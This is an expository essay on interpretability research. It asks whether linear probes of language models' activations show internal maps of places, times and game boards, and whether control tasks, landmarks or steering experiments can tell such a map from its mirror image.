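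In a further experiment, Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from country membership. R² dropped to 0.01 or less, as expected if the probe had been relying mostly on countries. But a new probe fitted to the remainder ordered places within their countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, higher than before the removal. This probe had to use the same direction for north in France as in Brazil, which suggests that the network represents north in a partly similar way across many countries. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions can combine many unrelated local clues, such as the names of provinces.

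The simple version of the country-membership explanation therefore looks wrong, because it predicts no order within countries and no information about missing countries. It remains plausible that the network sorts places mainly by country and region, with a weak, imprecise layout inside them.

### How much the names give away

The spelling of a name already contains some information about its place or date. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained predictors only on counts of two-, three- and four-character sequences in each name, using the same training and test items as the original study. Without access to a language model, these predictors reached an R² of 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places and 0.60 for the historical figures' year of death. Some names include a state, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", and spelling often shows which language a name comes from.

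Garg suggests measuring how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the network's activations cover:

(R² of the probe − R² from spelling) / (1 − R² from spelling).

For Llama-2-70B on world places this is (0.91 − 0.61) / 0.39, or about 0.77, so the network clearly contributes something beyond the names. The value is 0.58 for historical figures, 0.54 for headlines and 0.86 for artworks. These figures are rough because a better predictor based on spelling would lower them, while the assumption that a perfect score is attainable already makes them too low.

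For New York City, however, spelling alone reaches 0.33, since many of the names contain a borough or a number. Llama-2-70B's 0.359 is within the margin of error of that score, and Llama-2-7B's 0.219 is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Their New York scores give no evidence of even a rudimentary one, nor does the near-random result for missing boroughs.

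Word embeddings predict coordinates about as well as spelling does. In Barenholtz's tests, averaging the embeddings of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for world places. Embeddings learned for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between towns with the same name, reached 0.79. Their median error was still 2,448 kilometres, compared with 758 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. The decoded map may therefore reflect the text written about places rather than the places themselves, but the coordinates can be decoded either way.

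### Other models

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, repeated the world-places test on about ten more model families, including GPT-2, OPT and BERT. Even tiny models gave a blurry world map, and accuracy rose steadily with size. To check that larger models weren't scoring better only because their activations are longer, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself, which doubled its length without adding information and lowered the scores slightly.

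The larger models' errors were also spread more unevenly across countries. Errors shrank on every continent, but the gap between continents didn't narrow significantly, and the probes did worst in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Countries that the training text mentioned more often tended to have smaller errors, but a place's population made no difference. A single R² for the whole world may therefore not show that a map is good for Europe and poor for much of the southern hemisphere.

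*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained models, including Llama-3.2-1B, on statements about how nearby places lie relative to one another. A linear probe then recovered the places' two coordinates with scores of 0.97 and 0.99. When the models were trained on shortest routes instead, the linear probe scored only 0.68 and 0.69, while a nonlinear probe still reached 0.99 on both. The positions are recoverable in the second case, but no single direction in activation space represents east well. The argument that one orientation carries over from region to region depends on having such a direction.

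*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports smaller errors when decoding coordinates from GPT, Qwen and Gemma models tuned with location information than from untuned versions. Since the tuned models received the location in their input, successful decoding shows that they preserve it through their layers, but is weaker evidence about what a model learns from ordinary text.

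*The Other Mind* (2025) fitted linear probes to ten models and found that early layers reflect the numerical size of a year, while deeper layers increasingly reflect its distance from a reference time. If a layer recorded only a year's distance from 2020, then 2010 and 2030 would look the same, and the probe would need some other feature to tell which came first.

Tests of newer models' answers, rather than their internals, show the same coarse pattern as the probes. *GPSBench* (2026) gave 14 models pairs of coordinates and asked what was there. The models named the right country between 59% and 97% of the time, but the right city at most 23% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on both, and GPT-5.1 got 81% of countries and 13% of cities.

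Models seem particularly prone to mixing up directions such as east and west, even when their activations contain decodable information about direction. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, asked Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters about the positions of British council wards. A model counted as consistent only if it answered correctly both that one ward was west of another and that it was not east of it. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was moderate, but consistency was low. Yet for most of the models outside the Mistral family, linear classifiers trained on the activations could identify spatial concepts such as direction, even in a region they hadn't been trained on.

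## Does the probe find left and right in the network, or supply them?

A probe fitted to real coordinates gets its left and right from the labels. If a researcher reversed the sign of every longitude before fitting, so that Lisbon lay at 9 degrees east and Berlin at 13 degrees west, the probe would fit this mirrored world exactly as well as the real one. A high score can show that places lie in the correct order along some direction in the activations, but not which end of that direction represents east in the network.

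### Fitting a mirrored world

Take the ridge probe again, with activations A, real coordinates Y (latitude in the first column, longitude in the second) and weights W. Let M be the matrix

M = [ 1 0 ; 0 −1 ],

which reverses the sign of the second column of whatever table it multiplies from the right. YM is then the list of mirrored coordinates, and WM is the same probe with its longitude weights negated. Reversing signs doesn't change a sum of squares, so

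‖YM − A(WM)‖² + λ‖WM‖² = ‖(Y − AW)M‖² + λ‖WM‖² = ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

Every probe for the real world therefore has a partner for the mirrored world with the same errors and the same penalty, and the best probe for one is the partner of the best probe for the other. The formula for the ridge solution gives the same result directly:

(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀ(YM) = ŴM.

Cross-validation picks the same λ in both cases. R² on unseen places is also the same, because the mean longitude changes sign along with the labels and predictions. Mirroring lowers R² only if it changes the predictions but not the labels.

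Suppose activations had two numbers, (10, 7) for Lisbon and (20, −1.5) for Berlin. Longitude weights of 0.5 and −2 give 5 − 14 = −9 for Lisbon and 10 + 3 = 13 for Berlin. Weights of −0.5 and 2 give 9 for Lisbon and −13 for Berlin. The activations are the same in both cases, and only the labels give a reason to choose one set of weights over the other.

The derivation uses only MMᵀ = I, so a probe would fit a world map rotated by 30 degrees with the same total squared error. A probe with hidden layers is no better at detecting a reflection, because negating the weights into its longitude output also mirrors its predictions.

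Many studies use classifiers instead, with categories such as "left" and "right". *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual form, in which each category i has its own weights wᵢ and the probe picks the category with the highest score wᵢ·h for an activation h. If a researcher swapped the labels "left" and "right" throughout the data, training would swap the two categories' weights, and the probe would make the same number of mistakes.

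Even the simplest linear probe can turn a mirror-image map into the correct one. Researchers nonetheless often defend linear probes as too simple to perform the computation they are meant to detect in the network. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives this reason for using them to find out whether models encode direction and orientation.

### What the labels fix

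Predicting the labels is still a demanding test of whether the activations encode where places lie relative to one another. Suppose the researcher reversed the longitudes of a random half of the places, so that Lisbon stayed in the west while nearby Porto moved to the east. No probe could predict which of the unseen places the researcher had reversed, so R² for longitude would drop to about 0. A high R² on consistent labels therefore shows that a weighted sum of the activations can place Porto near Lisbon, Berlin well to one side of them, and Warsaw further along on the same side. It leaves open only the sign of each coordinate.

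A high R² also doesn't show how much of the variation among activations the map accounts for. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a probe can reach a high R² whether the property it decodes accounts for most of that variation or only a small share.

A search without labels can find a direction but leave its sign undetermined. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) looked for a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. It paired each question with the answer "Yes" and then with "No", and searched for a direction that classifies exactly one of the two statements as true. If a direction meets this condition perfectly, so does its opposite, with true and false swapped. Someone therefore has to specify which end means "true", and in an ordinary probe the labels provide that information.

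If a network's map is mirrored and its next layer's weights are mirrored to match, the network behaves exactly as before. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) adds that when two networks give identical output scores for every input, the activations feeding their final layers can differ only by an invertible linear transformation (under some technical conditions). Each network needs its own probe, but the probes' predictions agree. Whether a direction works as east in a particular network depends on how the later layers use it, which a probe doesn't examine.

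### Random labels

Given enough labelled examples, a probe could also learn the whole task itself, rather than just choose a sign. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this that researchers still use. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, in 45 categories, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random category and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these assignments only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

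The linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the random one. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most common way of constraining such probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

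Selectivity can't detect a reflection either. Mirrored labels get the same score as real ones, and subtracting the same control score from both leaves them equal. The original control is also limited for maps of cities because, as Hewitt and Liang note, a probe can do better than chance on it only for words in its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on places that weren't in the training data, so no probe could have predicted random coordinates for them better than chance.

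*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels measure what they are supposed to. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, this made it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for a random task. This explanation seems right, because any activation that identifies a word is enough to look up the word's random category. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations. This measure reflects the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy, but mirrored labels should take the same effort.

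Later work still uses controls, but often ones that preserve part of the data's structure. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied networks that keep track of a changing state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Its control moved whole sequences of labels from one input to another. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored almost 100%.

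*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would, when transplanted, let the model recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early an activation comes. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. The probes trained on the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases. How much a control reveals about any probe depends on the rival explanation it tests. *Excess Separability* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control.

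### A robot with left and right exchanged

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used a control that comes close to a mirror test. They trained a 350-million-parameter language model on programs for Karel, a simulated robot on an 8-by-8 grid containing obstacles and markers. The robot's five instructions are to move one space forward (unless an obstacle is in the way), turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up.

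Each of the 500,000 training texts contained five starting grids, the five grids a program produced from them, and then the program itself, a random list of six to ten instructions. The texts never showed a grid partway through a program. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

Jin and Rinard averaged the model's activations over all layers as it wrote each program, giving 1,024 numbers per instruction. They trained probes to predict, at each instruction, the robot's position relative to its starting square, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle lay directly ahead. Their overall score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

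A probe could score well even if the activations contain only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, because the probe might learn to follow the instructions itself. Random labels can't test this explanation, because they don't come from following instructions by any rule. Jin and Rinard instead kept the programs and the activations and changed what the instructions mean. In the "flip" version, turnRight turns the robot left and turnLeft turns it right. In the "adversarial" version, all five instructions change. For example, turnRight moves the robot forward and move turns it left.

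They then reran every program under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new results from the old activations. If the activations held only a list of instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones. The table gives the scores for the robot's current state.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | Adversarial meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
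| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The original meanings scored higher every time, and Jin and Rinard concluded that the activations contain more than a list of instructions. The gap between the original and flip scores is small but doesn't look like noise. It was near zero early in training, when the model kept writing the same few programs, and grew as the model learned to write correct ones.

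### Why exchanging left and right makes so little difference

Jin and Rinard note that without obstacles, the flip only reflects the robot's path. A robot that starts facing north, turns right and moves ends up one space east of its starting square, facing east. Under the flip, it ends up one space west, facing west. A probe that can read the original result from the activations can produce the flipped one by swapping its weights for east and west. If every robot started facing north on an empty grid, the best linear probes would therefore score exactly the same for both versions, however well the network tracked the robot.

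Obstacles break this symmetry. If there is one just west of the starting square, the flipped robot stays where it is, so reflecting the original path gives the wrong position. Reflection also doesn't show whether an obstacle is ahead of the flipped robot, because the two robots may be facing different squares.

The starting direction probably contributes to the gap as well. For a robot that starts facing east, the flip exchanges north and south instead of east and west. If two robots now face east, but one started facing north and the other east, the flip makes the first face west and leaves the second facing east. No single reflection works for both, so the probe has to combine the robot's present direction with its starting direction. Linear probes are poor at such combinations, which may be why the linear probe shows the largest gap.

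I inferred this explanation from the design, and Jin and Rinard didn't test it directly, but one of their additional results supports it. In a version of the experiment that hid the resulting grids from the model, they broke down the linear probe's flip gap by feature and by the number of instructions the robot had carried out. The gap reached 3.1 points for the direction the robot faced, but never exceeded 0.6 for position or 0.8 for obstacles ahead. Obstacles can't stop a robot from turning, so they can't explain the gap in direction.

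Jin and Rinard's follow-up, *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), points to the same conclusion. When they exchanged the two turning instructions, the differences in score centred on zero. They attributed this to the exchange mostly reflecting the robot along its starting axis.

So the flip control can show that activations contain results specific to the original meanings, but only where the flipped world isn't a simple mirror image of the original. It doesn't show that any direction in activation space represents "right" in the network.

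### Criticism of the flip control

Few researchers apart from Jin and Rinard seem to have used the flip control, and the most specific criticism of it comes from their own follow-up. It points out that the model in the original experiment had already seen the resulting grids. Those grids show where the robot ends up under the original meanings, so the model could have copied hints about the original path from its input into its activations. Those hints would be less useful to a probe for the flipped path.

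The version with hidden results suggests that this matters a lot. Jin and Rinard replaced the resulting grids with empty ones and made the model write out the correct programs. For the robot's current state, the flip gap shrank to 0.4 points for the linear probe, 0.1 for the probe with one hidden layer and 0.2 for the probe with two. The gap may have shrunk partly because the probes did worse overall, since the model could no longer predict the next instruction.

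But the state one instruction earlier was still easy to decode. A probe with one hidden layer scored 79.8 under the original meanings, compared with 83.6 when the results were included in the model's input. The flip gap, however, fell from 1.9 points to 0.3, so most of the original gap probably came from the visible results. This isn't a clean comparison, because the training data contained no empty result grids. For the linear probe's current-state score, even the tiny remaining gap grew steadily as the model improved.

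The adversarial gap remained, at 15.1 points for the same probe and the same earlier state. However, the follow-up raises the possibility that the adversarial task is simply harder. Four of the five instructions turn the robot under the adversarial meanings, compared with two under the original ones, so its direction is presumably harder to track.

Popular accounts of the experiment make the control sound more decisive than it was. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Jin describes a "Bizarro World" in which directions like "up" mean "down", and argues that a probe should struggle there if the model has encoded the original movements. But if swapping up and down only mirrors the world, a probe would do equally well in both, even if the model had encoded every movement perfectly. Rinard adds in the same article that the experiments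 weren't designed to show whether the model uses its internal picture of the grid to solve the puzzles.

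## How many landmarks does it take to rule out the mirror image?

In Jin and Rinard's experiment, an obstacle beside the starting square could distinguish the robot's path from its mirror image. Landmarks can likewise distinguish a map from its mirror image if the researcher knows each landmark's real position and the internal state that corresponds to it. The number needed depends on the domain's symmetries and on how freely the researcher may adjust the internal map to make it fit.

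### If distances are trusted

Suppose the researcher has found the plane in activation space that contains a flat internal map, and trusts the map's distances. The map can then slide, turn and flip over, but not stretch. One landmark fixes a single point, and the map can still turn around it.

Suppose the first two landmarks are A and B from the triangle with unequal sides, at (0, 0) and (4, 0). C is √10 kilometres from A and √18 kilometres from B, and these distances allow it to be at either (1, 3) or (1, −3). Two landmarks therefore rule out every reflection except the one across the line through them.

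The reflected map puts the third place 6 kilometres too far south, so a researcher who knows that it really lies at (1, 3) can rule that map out. A third landmark at (5, 0) wouldn't help, because the reflection doesn't move points on the line AB. One at (5, 0.1) would help only if the internal map were very accurate, since the reflection moves it by just 200 metres. A timeline needs two landmarks instead of three, because a single dated event can't rule out a reversal around its own date.

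### If the map can stretch

A linear probe can also stretch and shear the map. In two dimensions, it converts internal coordinates (u, v) into real ones with the formulas x = au + bv + e and y = cu + dv + f. The formulas have six unknowns, and three landmarks give exactly six equations.

If the activations for A, B and C are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and C's real position is (1, 3), the formulas x = 4u + v and y = 3v fit all three landmarks perfectly. If the researcher had wrongly recorded C at (1, −3), x = 4u + v and y = −3v would also fit perfectly. So would x = u + 4v and y = 3u if the labels of B and C were swapped. Three landmarks can always be fitted exactly, provided their activations don't lie on one line, so a perfect fit to three is no evidence of a map.

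A fourth landmark, D, is the first that can test the formulas. If its activation is at (2, 1), the three sets of formulas predict (9, 3), (9, −3) and (6, 6), and D's real position can match only one of them. But D can reveal the mistake about C only if it lies off the line AB. If D's activation were at (1.25, 0), the correct and mirrored formulas would both predict (5, 0). If the researcher had mirrored all four labels, the fit would again be perfect, as the ridge formula showed for probes in general.

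These counts assume someone has already found the right plane. For each map coordinate, a probe that uses all 4,096 numbers of a Llama-2-7B activation has 4,096 weights and a constant. Without a penalty on large weights, it can generally fit 4,097 landmarks exactly, so the 4,098th is the first it might fail to fit. Such a probe would therefore fit a few hundred capital cities perfectly whatever the network had learned, and only its predictions for cities left out of the fitting would be informative.

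### The symmetries of Othello

A game board needs far fewer landmarks, because the rules already exclude most possible confusions. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour.

The eight symmetries of a square are four rotations (including the one that does nothing) and four reflections. The rules of Othello treat all directions alike, so they stay the same under all eight. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) relies on this to train an Othello network on randomly rotated and reflected positions without changing the value the network should predict.

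For a network given only lists of moves, the symmetry must also preserve the opening position. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained such a network, Othello-GPT, and list the four possible opening moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4 in *Emergent World Representations*. Those moves are legal only if Black starts on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. A half-turn preserves this position because it swaps the two black discs with each other and the two white discs with each other. A reflection in either diagonal also preserves it, swapping one pair and leaving the other in place. A quarter-turn, a left–right reflection or a top–bottom reflection does not, because each puts black discs where the white ones were. This leaves four symmetries, counting the one that does nothing, and two of them are reflections.

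So even a complete list of legal games, with an anonymous symbol for each square, would leave four possible arrangements of the board. The main training set doesn't favour any of them, since Li and colleagues drew its 20 million games uniformly from the tree of legal games.

Such a difference is easy to miss in their notation. They use letters for rows and numbers for columns, whereas Othello players do the opposite. Confusing the two conventions reflects the board in a diagonal but doesn't change the list of opening moves. Under tournament rules, Black starts on D5 and E4, so the opening moves are C4, D3, E6 and F5. The printed list differs from this one and describes the mirror image of a tournament board.

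### Move tokens as landmarks

The researchers know which square each token (the symbol for a move) stands for. Othello-GPT has 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, and the fourth token stands for A4. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts this convention among the "bridge principles" that connect the network to the game. The network receives no information about how the squares are arranged.

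Knowing the true square of one token is enough to choose among the four arrangements, as long as that square isn't on a main diagonal. For example, the token for C5 lands on C5, D6, E3 or F4, depending on the arrangement. Any of 48 of the 60 tokens would work. The other 12 are for squares on a main diagonal, and reflecting the board in that diagonal doesn't move them, so a landmark there leaves two possible arrangements.

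Training data can also break the symmetry. To check that Othello-GPT wasn't just memorising games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games that never opened with C5. The new copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time, versus 0.01% for the original. Every symmetry except the one that leaves all squares in place moves C5 to another opening, so someone who knew which opening was missing could in principle identify every square from the anonymous lists.

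In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) separated the tokens from the board by training one network on both ordinary Othello and Iago, a version with the same rules but shuffled tokens. They fitted linear probes for the state of each square in each game and compared the probes' directions in activation space. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.03, no better than chance. After they aligned the two sets of directions with an orthogonal matrix, it rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled probes aligned in the same way. The network evidently arranges both boards alike, but fitting the matrix relied on knowing which square in one game corresponds to which in the other.

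These symmetries also limit the conclusion of *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and aligned pairs of them without specifying which activations corresponded. The aligned activations had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.97. For the randomly generated games, however, a model could only narrow the positions down to the four arrangements. The paper also shows that the square whose embedding is closest to that of a predicted move is often its neighbour on the board, but this would also be true on a reflected board.

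### Editing a single square

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its internal board by changing one square of it. They first trained small nonlinear probes to decode whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. To change a square, they adjusted the activation x in small steps,

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board and α sets the size of the step. They repeated this at several successive layers, because later layers would otherwise take in information about the old board.

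They then took the N moves to which the network gave the highest probabilities, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. The error was the number of illegal moves among them plus the number of legal moves missing. It averaged 0.12 over 1,000 positions that can occur in legal play and 0.06 over 1,000 that can't. Without the edit, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so it adds two to the error. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at most about 60 of the 1,000 edits led to any mistake.

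In a simple position, this score can separate an edited square from its symmetric counterpart. Suppose Black opens with C5, which turns D5 black, and the researcher changes D4 from black to white. White's legal moves are now B6, C6, D6, E6 and F6. A half-turn of the board takes D4 to E5. If the researcher had changed E5 instead, the legal moves would be B5, C3, C4 and C6. The two lists share only C6, so a network that acted on the wrong square would make at least six errors.

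The low averages are therefore good evidence that the edits usually affected the intended square and not its counterpart. The tokens make this inference possible because they identify both the square to be edited and the moves to be scored. The reported baseline involves no edit, so a stricter comparison would edit the counterpart on purpose and check that the predictions change to match.

### Rotated and scrambled words

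In the Othello work, researchers use the landmarks to interpret the network, but Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave landmarks to the language models themselves in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. Each prompt contained 20 small grids, all zeros except for a single 1. Each grid was labelled with a word for the position of its 1, such as "northeast", and the model then had to label a new grid.

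The models could have memorised such examples from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also changed the meanings of the words. In the rotated worlds, they turned all eight compass words by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so that "north" might mean east and "south" might mean west. In the scrambled worlds, they assigned the words to directions at random. A model that has learned how the directions relate to one another should do well in the rotated worlds but not in the scrambled ones.

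The models tested were four GPT-2 models and GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The GPT-2 models did about as well as guessing. The table gives the share of GPT-3's first answers that were correct.

| Test | Original | Rotated | Scrambled | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New grids, compass words | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| New grids, words such as "left" and "up" | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
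| Compass words missing from the prompt | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| The same, exact matches only | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

In the last two rows, the prompt covered only part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast, and the test was on directions such as south and west. In principle, those examples are enough to rule out the mirror image. One labelled direction still allows one reflection of the compass, and a second rules it out unless it is directly opposite the first. North and south alone, for example, would leave east and west interchangeable.

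Rotation made almost no difference to GPT-3, which suggests that it took the orientation from the examples in the prompt. The result for missing words is weaker than it looks because the main scoring accepted part of the right answer, such as "red" for "deep tuscan red", so "south" would count for "southwest". When only exact answers counted, GPT-3 did slightly worse than guessing among the eight words. The low scrambled score in this test is also uninformative, since nobody could work out a randomly assigned word that the prompt never used.

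Patel and Pavlick rotated the compass but did not reflect it. For position words, they swapped pairs such as "left" and "right". Swapping only left and right mirrors the grid, while also swapping up and down rotates it by 180 degrees, and their description fits both. The experiment therefore shows more about rotation than about mirror images.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that language models evaluated chess positions less accurately when the board was rotated. The paper suggests that the models may in effect have learned one method for positions written in the usual way and a less accurate one for transformed positions. Chess has fewer symmetries than Othello because pawns move in only one direction. If neither side can castle, a left–right reflection preserves the rules, but a half-turn does so only if the two sides also exchange colours.

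### Rats in a rectangular box

Psychologists have studied the same ambiguity in animals. In 1986, Ken Cheng let rats find food in a 120 by 60 centimetre box, as Cheng and Newcombe describe in *Geometry, features, and orientation in vertebrate animals*. After each rat had eaten some of the food, Cheng took the rat out. He buried the rest of the food at the same place in an identical box, turned that box at random, and put the rat in it 90 seconds after removing it from the first. The rats often dug in the right place, but they also dug at the place a half-turn away around the centre of the box.

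A rectangle has four symmetries: doing nothing, a half-turn and two reflections. Together they take the corner with the food to every other corner, but the rats confused only the places related by a half-turn. A rat facing the correct corner might have the long wall on its left and the short wall on its right. It would find the same arrangement at the diagonally opposite corner and the reverse at the other two. A rat that distinguishes left from right can therefore rule out the mirror-image corners without a landmark. This works because the rat always stands on the same side of the floor, whereas an activation space has no such fixed side.

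A landmark can rule out the half-turn. Hermer and Spelke (1996), in *Modularity and development*, hid keys in a corner of a small rectangular room and had 16 adults turn around with their eyes closed until they lost their bearings. In the first three trials with four white walls, the adults first searched the correct corner 26 times, the opposite corner 21 times and a mirror-image corner once. With one short wall coloured blue, they chose the correct corner 46 times out of 48. The blue wall touches two corners that are mirror images of each other, so the adults also had to remember whether it was to the left or right of the hiding place.

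Cheng's box already contained such landmarks. The corner panels had different textures and some of the corners had distinctive smells, but the rats still confused opposite places. Hermer and Spelke report that when Margules and Gallistel repeated the experiment in 1988 and disoriented the rats more thoroughly, the rats searched the two places equally often. When the top of the box was open and the rats could see the room beyond, they usually went straight to the food. Young children in Hermer and Spelke's own experiments also used the shape of the room but ignored the colour of a wall.

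Disorientation matters because oriented rats readily navigate by smells and colours. Training also matters. Lee and Spelke (2010) note that trained rats learned to use features other than the room's shape. In Cheng's version with the food always in the same corner, rats came to prefer that corner but still made many half-turn errors.

Training did not always resolve the ambiguity. Cheng and Newcombe describe a swimming-pool experiment by Benhamou and Poucet in which rats had to find a target among distinctive objects. The rats chose correctly 65% of the time when the layout of the objects identified the target. When the layout fitted three places equally well and only the objects' identities distinguished the right one, the rats scored 31% after 75 trials, which is about chance.

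## Can steering show that a direction stands for left rather than right?

A probe fitted to mirrored labels scores exactly as well as one fitted to real labels, but its "right" is the opposite direction in activation space. Steering can show which probe has left and right swapped. If a researcher adds a probe's "right" direction to the activations of a network that drives a robot, and the robot turns left, the direction is mislabelled. This test only works if an edit and its opposite have opposite effects on behaviour, which many published interventions don't check. The clearest evidence so far comes from two 2026 studies of vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text.

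### Removing a direction and adding it

Researchers often test whether a network uses some information by ablation, which means removing the information from the activations and observing what goes wrong. Let x be an activation, and let v be the direction, of length 1, that a probe found for "right". Ablation subtracts the part of x that lies along v:

x′ = x − (x · v) v.

Replacing v with −v flips the sign of both x · v and v, so their product, (x · v)v, stays the same. Ablating "left" is therefore the same operation as ablating "right". If the robot gets lost afterwards, the network was using the direction, but the result doesn't show which end meant right.

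Steering moves x to x + αv or x − αv, where α is the size of the edit, and these are two different activations. Let m be the network's preference for right, such as the log-probability of the answer "right" minus that of "left". The effects of the two edits can then be split into

S = ½ [ m(x + αv) − m(x − αv) ] and D = ½ [ m(x + αv) + m(x − αv) ] − m(x).

S measures how far the two edits push the preference in opposite directions, and D measures the shift they have in common. Reversing v changes the sign of S but leaves D unchanged, so only S can show which way v points.

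Suppose m starts at 0.2. If the edit towards "right" raises it to 2.2 and the opposite edit lowers it to −1.8, then S = 2 and D = 0. If both edits raise it to 1.2, then S = 0 and D = 1. A researcher who tried only +v would see the preference for right increase in both cases and, in the second, would wrongly conclude that v means "right".

This can easily happen with large edits, which push activations outside their normal range and may make the network give a default answer. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) reports two language models with such a default, which scored 50% on descriptions of simple scenes by nearly always answering "left" or "above". When the researchers swapped the positions of the two objects, neither model ever got both versions of a scene right.

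### Aiming at the mirror image

Many edits move an activation towards a particular place, not just in a direction. Suppose a researcher moves the activation for Prague towards the position of Paris, about 12 degrees further west and 1 degree further south. The network then becomes more likely to answer France when asked which country the city is in. The edit may have moved the city west on an internal map, or any large edit may make a frequently mentioned country like France a more likely answer.

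The mirror-target control distinguishes between these explanations. The researcher makes a matched edit towards a point in western Ukraine that is as far east of Prague as Paris is west of it. If the network uses the map, this edit should make Ukraine a more likely answer and France a less likely one. If France still becomes more likely, the original result did not depend on the edit pointing west.

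Matching the two edits takes some care. Let e and n be the changes in activation that correspond to one degree east and one degree north. The edit towards Paris is −12e − n, and its mirror image is 12e − n. Their squared lengths are

144‖e‖² + ‖n‖² + 24 e·n and 144‖e‖² + ‖n‖² − 24 e·n,

which are equal only if e and n are perpendicular. Otherwise, the researcher has to rescale one of the edits. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found that the horizontal and vertical directions were highly correlated in some of the models they examined, so the difference can matter.

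Random edits of the same size are a useful control, but a weaker one than the mirror-target edit. They show how much damage an edit of that size does in general. But in a space of several thousand dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the east–west direction, so a random edit hardly changes the decoded position. The mirror-target edit uses the map's own directions at full strength and differs from the edit being tested only in sign.

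The researcher should also fit the direction on one task and measure behaviour on another. If the probe is trained on sentences that contain the word "left", and the test is whether the network outputs "left", the direction may just promote that word.

The following figures are invented. A network drives a delivery robot through 100 T-junctions. The destination is to the left at 50 of them and to the right at the other 50. A researcher found the direction for "right" with a probe trained on a different task, in which the network read descriptions of rooms. All the steering edits are the same size.

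| Edit (invented figures) | Left turns | Right turns | Stops | Turns towards the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 | 96 |
| Towards a target on the right | 9 | 88 | 3 | 58 |
| Towards its mirror image on the left | 87 | 10 | 3 | 58 |
| Random direction | 47 | 48 | 5 | 90 |
| Direction removed | 46 | 44 | 10 | 47 |

Removing the direction cuts the number of correct turns from 96 to 47, so the network evidently uses it. But the robot still turns left about as often as right, so the removal doesn't show which sign of the direction stands for left. The edits towards the target and its mirror image do show this, because they produce opposite turns. However, they have exactly the same effect on accuracy, so a researcher who recorded only correct turns couldn't distinguish them.

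The test assumes that the researcher knows which turns are left turns. This matters if someone mirrors the whole system.

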